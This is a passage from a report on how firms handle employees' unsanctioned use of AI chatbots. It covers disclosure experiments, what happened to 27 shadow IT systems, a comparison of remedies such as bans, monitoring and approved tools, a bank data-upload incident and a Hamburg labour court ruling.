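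Disclosure hardly changed managers' willingness to let analysts use ChatGPT, which rose by an average of 0.10 on a five-point scale, well within the range of chance. But managers' worries about leaks and false information counted for less with disclosure. Among managers who received no disclosure, willingness was 0.51 points lower for each extra point of worry, also on a five-point scale. Disclosure offset this by 0.55 points, so the link disappeared. By the same estimates, disclosure would raise willingness by about half a point for a manager whose worry is one standard deviation above average, and lower it by about a quarter of a point for one whose worry is one standard deviation below.

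The experiment has limits beyond its size. More than a quarter of the managers dropped out, the managers didn't know the analysts, and the students used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old. The experiment also left out the decision to disclose, which in a real firm is up to the analyst. An analyst who disclosed would give up credit for her hours, and her manager would, on average, be no more willing to let her use the tool.

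Students' answers give a rough idea of how much a disclosure rule would discourage AI use. At the American college, 40.9% expected to use AI if they had to cite it, about 12 points fewer than with no restrictions but far more than under a ban. Hwang and colleagues also found that people misjudge when a disclosure rule applies. Where clients allowed AI for some tasks, most clients thought disclosure was unnecessary, while roughly half of the freelancers thought they had to volunteer it. The researchers propose a "disclosure ladder", which nobody seems to have tested. It would require no disclosure for minor help, a brief note for supporting use, a summary of the process for substantial use, and prior approval or an audit for full automation.

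### What became of 27 hidden systems

A firm can also bring a hidden tool into the open and decide what to do with it. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 shadow IT systems that had come to light. The study draws on interviews with 29 people, mostly in 2015 and 2016. The organisations, headquartered in Germany or Switzerland, replaced 11 of the systems, left eight with the business units that had created them, transferred four to the IT department and shut down four without a replacement.

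Systems generally disappeared when they both used weak technology and depended on a few people or an unreliable supplier. A recycling company's truck computers ran on an outdated platform, and the developer went bankrupt. The company dropped the computers and put off replacing them because the task wasn't important enough. A reinsurer's Excel-based underwriting tool had similar faults, but sales staff needed its calculations, so the company replaced it.

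Good systems stayed in use, and the firm's IT rules strongly influenced which department ran them. A bank with strict rules moved a market data system to its IT department. A reinsurer with looser rules and an overstretched IT department let the business unit keep its disaster simulation. Trust affected how smoothly a replacement went. At one IT services firm, the person who had built a home-made planning database helped introduce its replacement and passed on what they knew.

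Most of the 27 histories come from a single interviewee, and the study includes only systems that people were willing to discuss. It also didn't measure whether staff went on to build new hidden systems. This gap matters more for AI, because Ruth could return to her chatbot in a minute, while rebuilding a home-made database that a firm has switched off takes months. The firm could buy accounts on the same chatbot, as the IT department took over the bank's system, but the tenders she had already pasted in would stay in her private account.

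### Remedies that undo each other

The table gives the likely effects of each remedy. Only some of them rest on direct measurement.

| Remedy | What the firm can see | Data risk | Usefulness to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on paper | Less, because remaining users hide | Lower if many people comply | Lost for those who comply |
| Ban with blocking and monitoring | More on company devices, nothing on private ones | Lower on company devices | Lost for those who comply |
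| Approved tool | Only what staff do with that tool | Lower for work that moves to it | Kept if it fits the job |
| Disclosure rule | More, if people comply | Little change, since the text has already left | Kept, but with less credit |
| Taking over a tool the firm finds | Full view of later use | Lower once the firm has a contract | Mostly kept |

Combining remedies can cancel their benefits. A disclosure rule works badly alongside a ban, because employees who disclose their AI use admit to breaking the ban. Monitoring can push use onto devices that the firm can't monitor, as it seems to have done with the personal laptops. In May 2026, an American community bank reported that an employee had used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application, according to Bello and Hastings. The bank then blocked unapproved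 AI sites and tightened access to its data. Blocking sites on the bank's computers would do little to stop uploads from a private phone, but limiting who can open the records would prevent everyone else from uploading them on any device.

Monitoring that informs users instead of blocking them might drive fewer people away. Canale and Soulis's detector works this way, but their test covered detection and not how employees responded to the notice.

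Employees can become less willing to use an approved tool if the firm also uses it to track and judge them, a practice several large companies have stopped. It is unknown whether a lower quota brings people back to the approved tool, because Gong and colleagues could not observe the use of outside chatbots when the Chinese medical-device company halved its target.

The law can also give a firm a reason not to track its employees' AI use. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court considered an employer that let staff use ChatGPT through personal accounts. Yang and colleagues report that the court ruled this was not monitoring as long as the employer didn't know who was using the tool, when or how much. Company accounts would give the employer those records and raise the legal questions that private accounts avoid.
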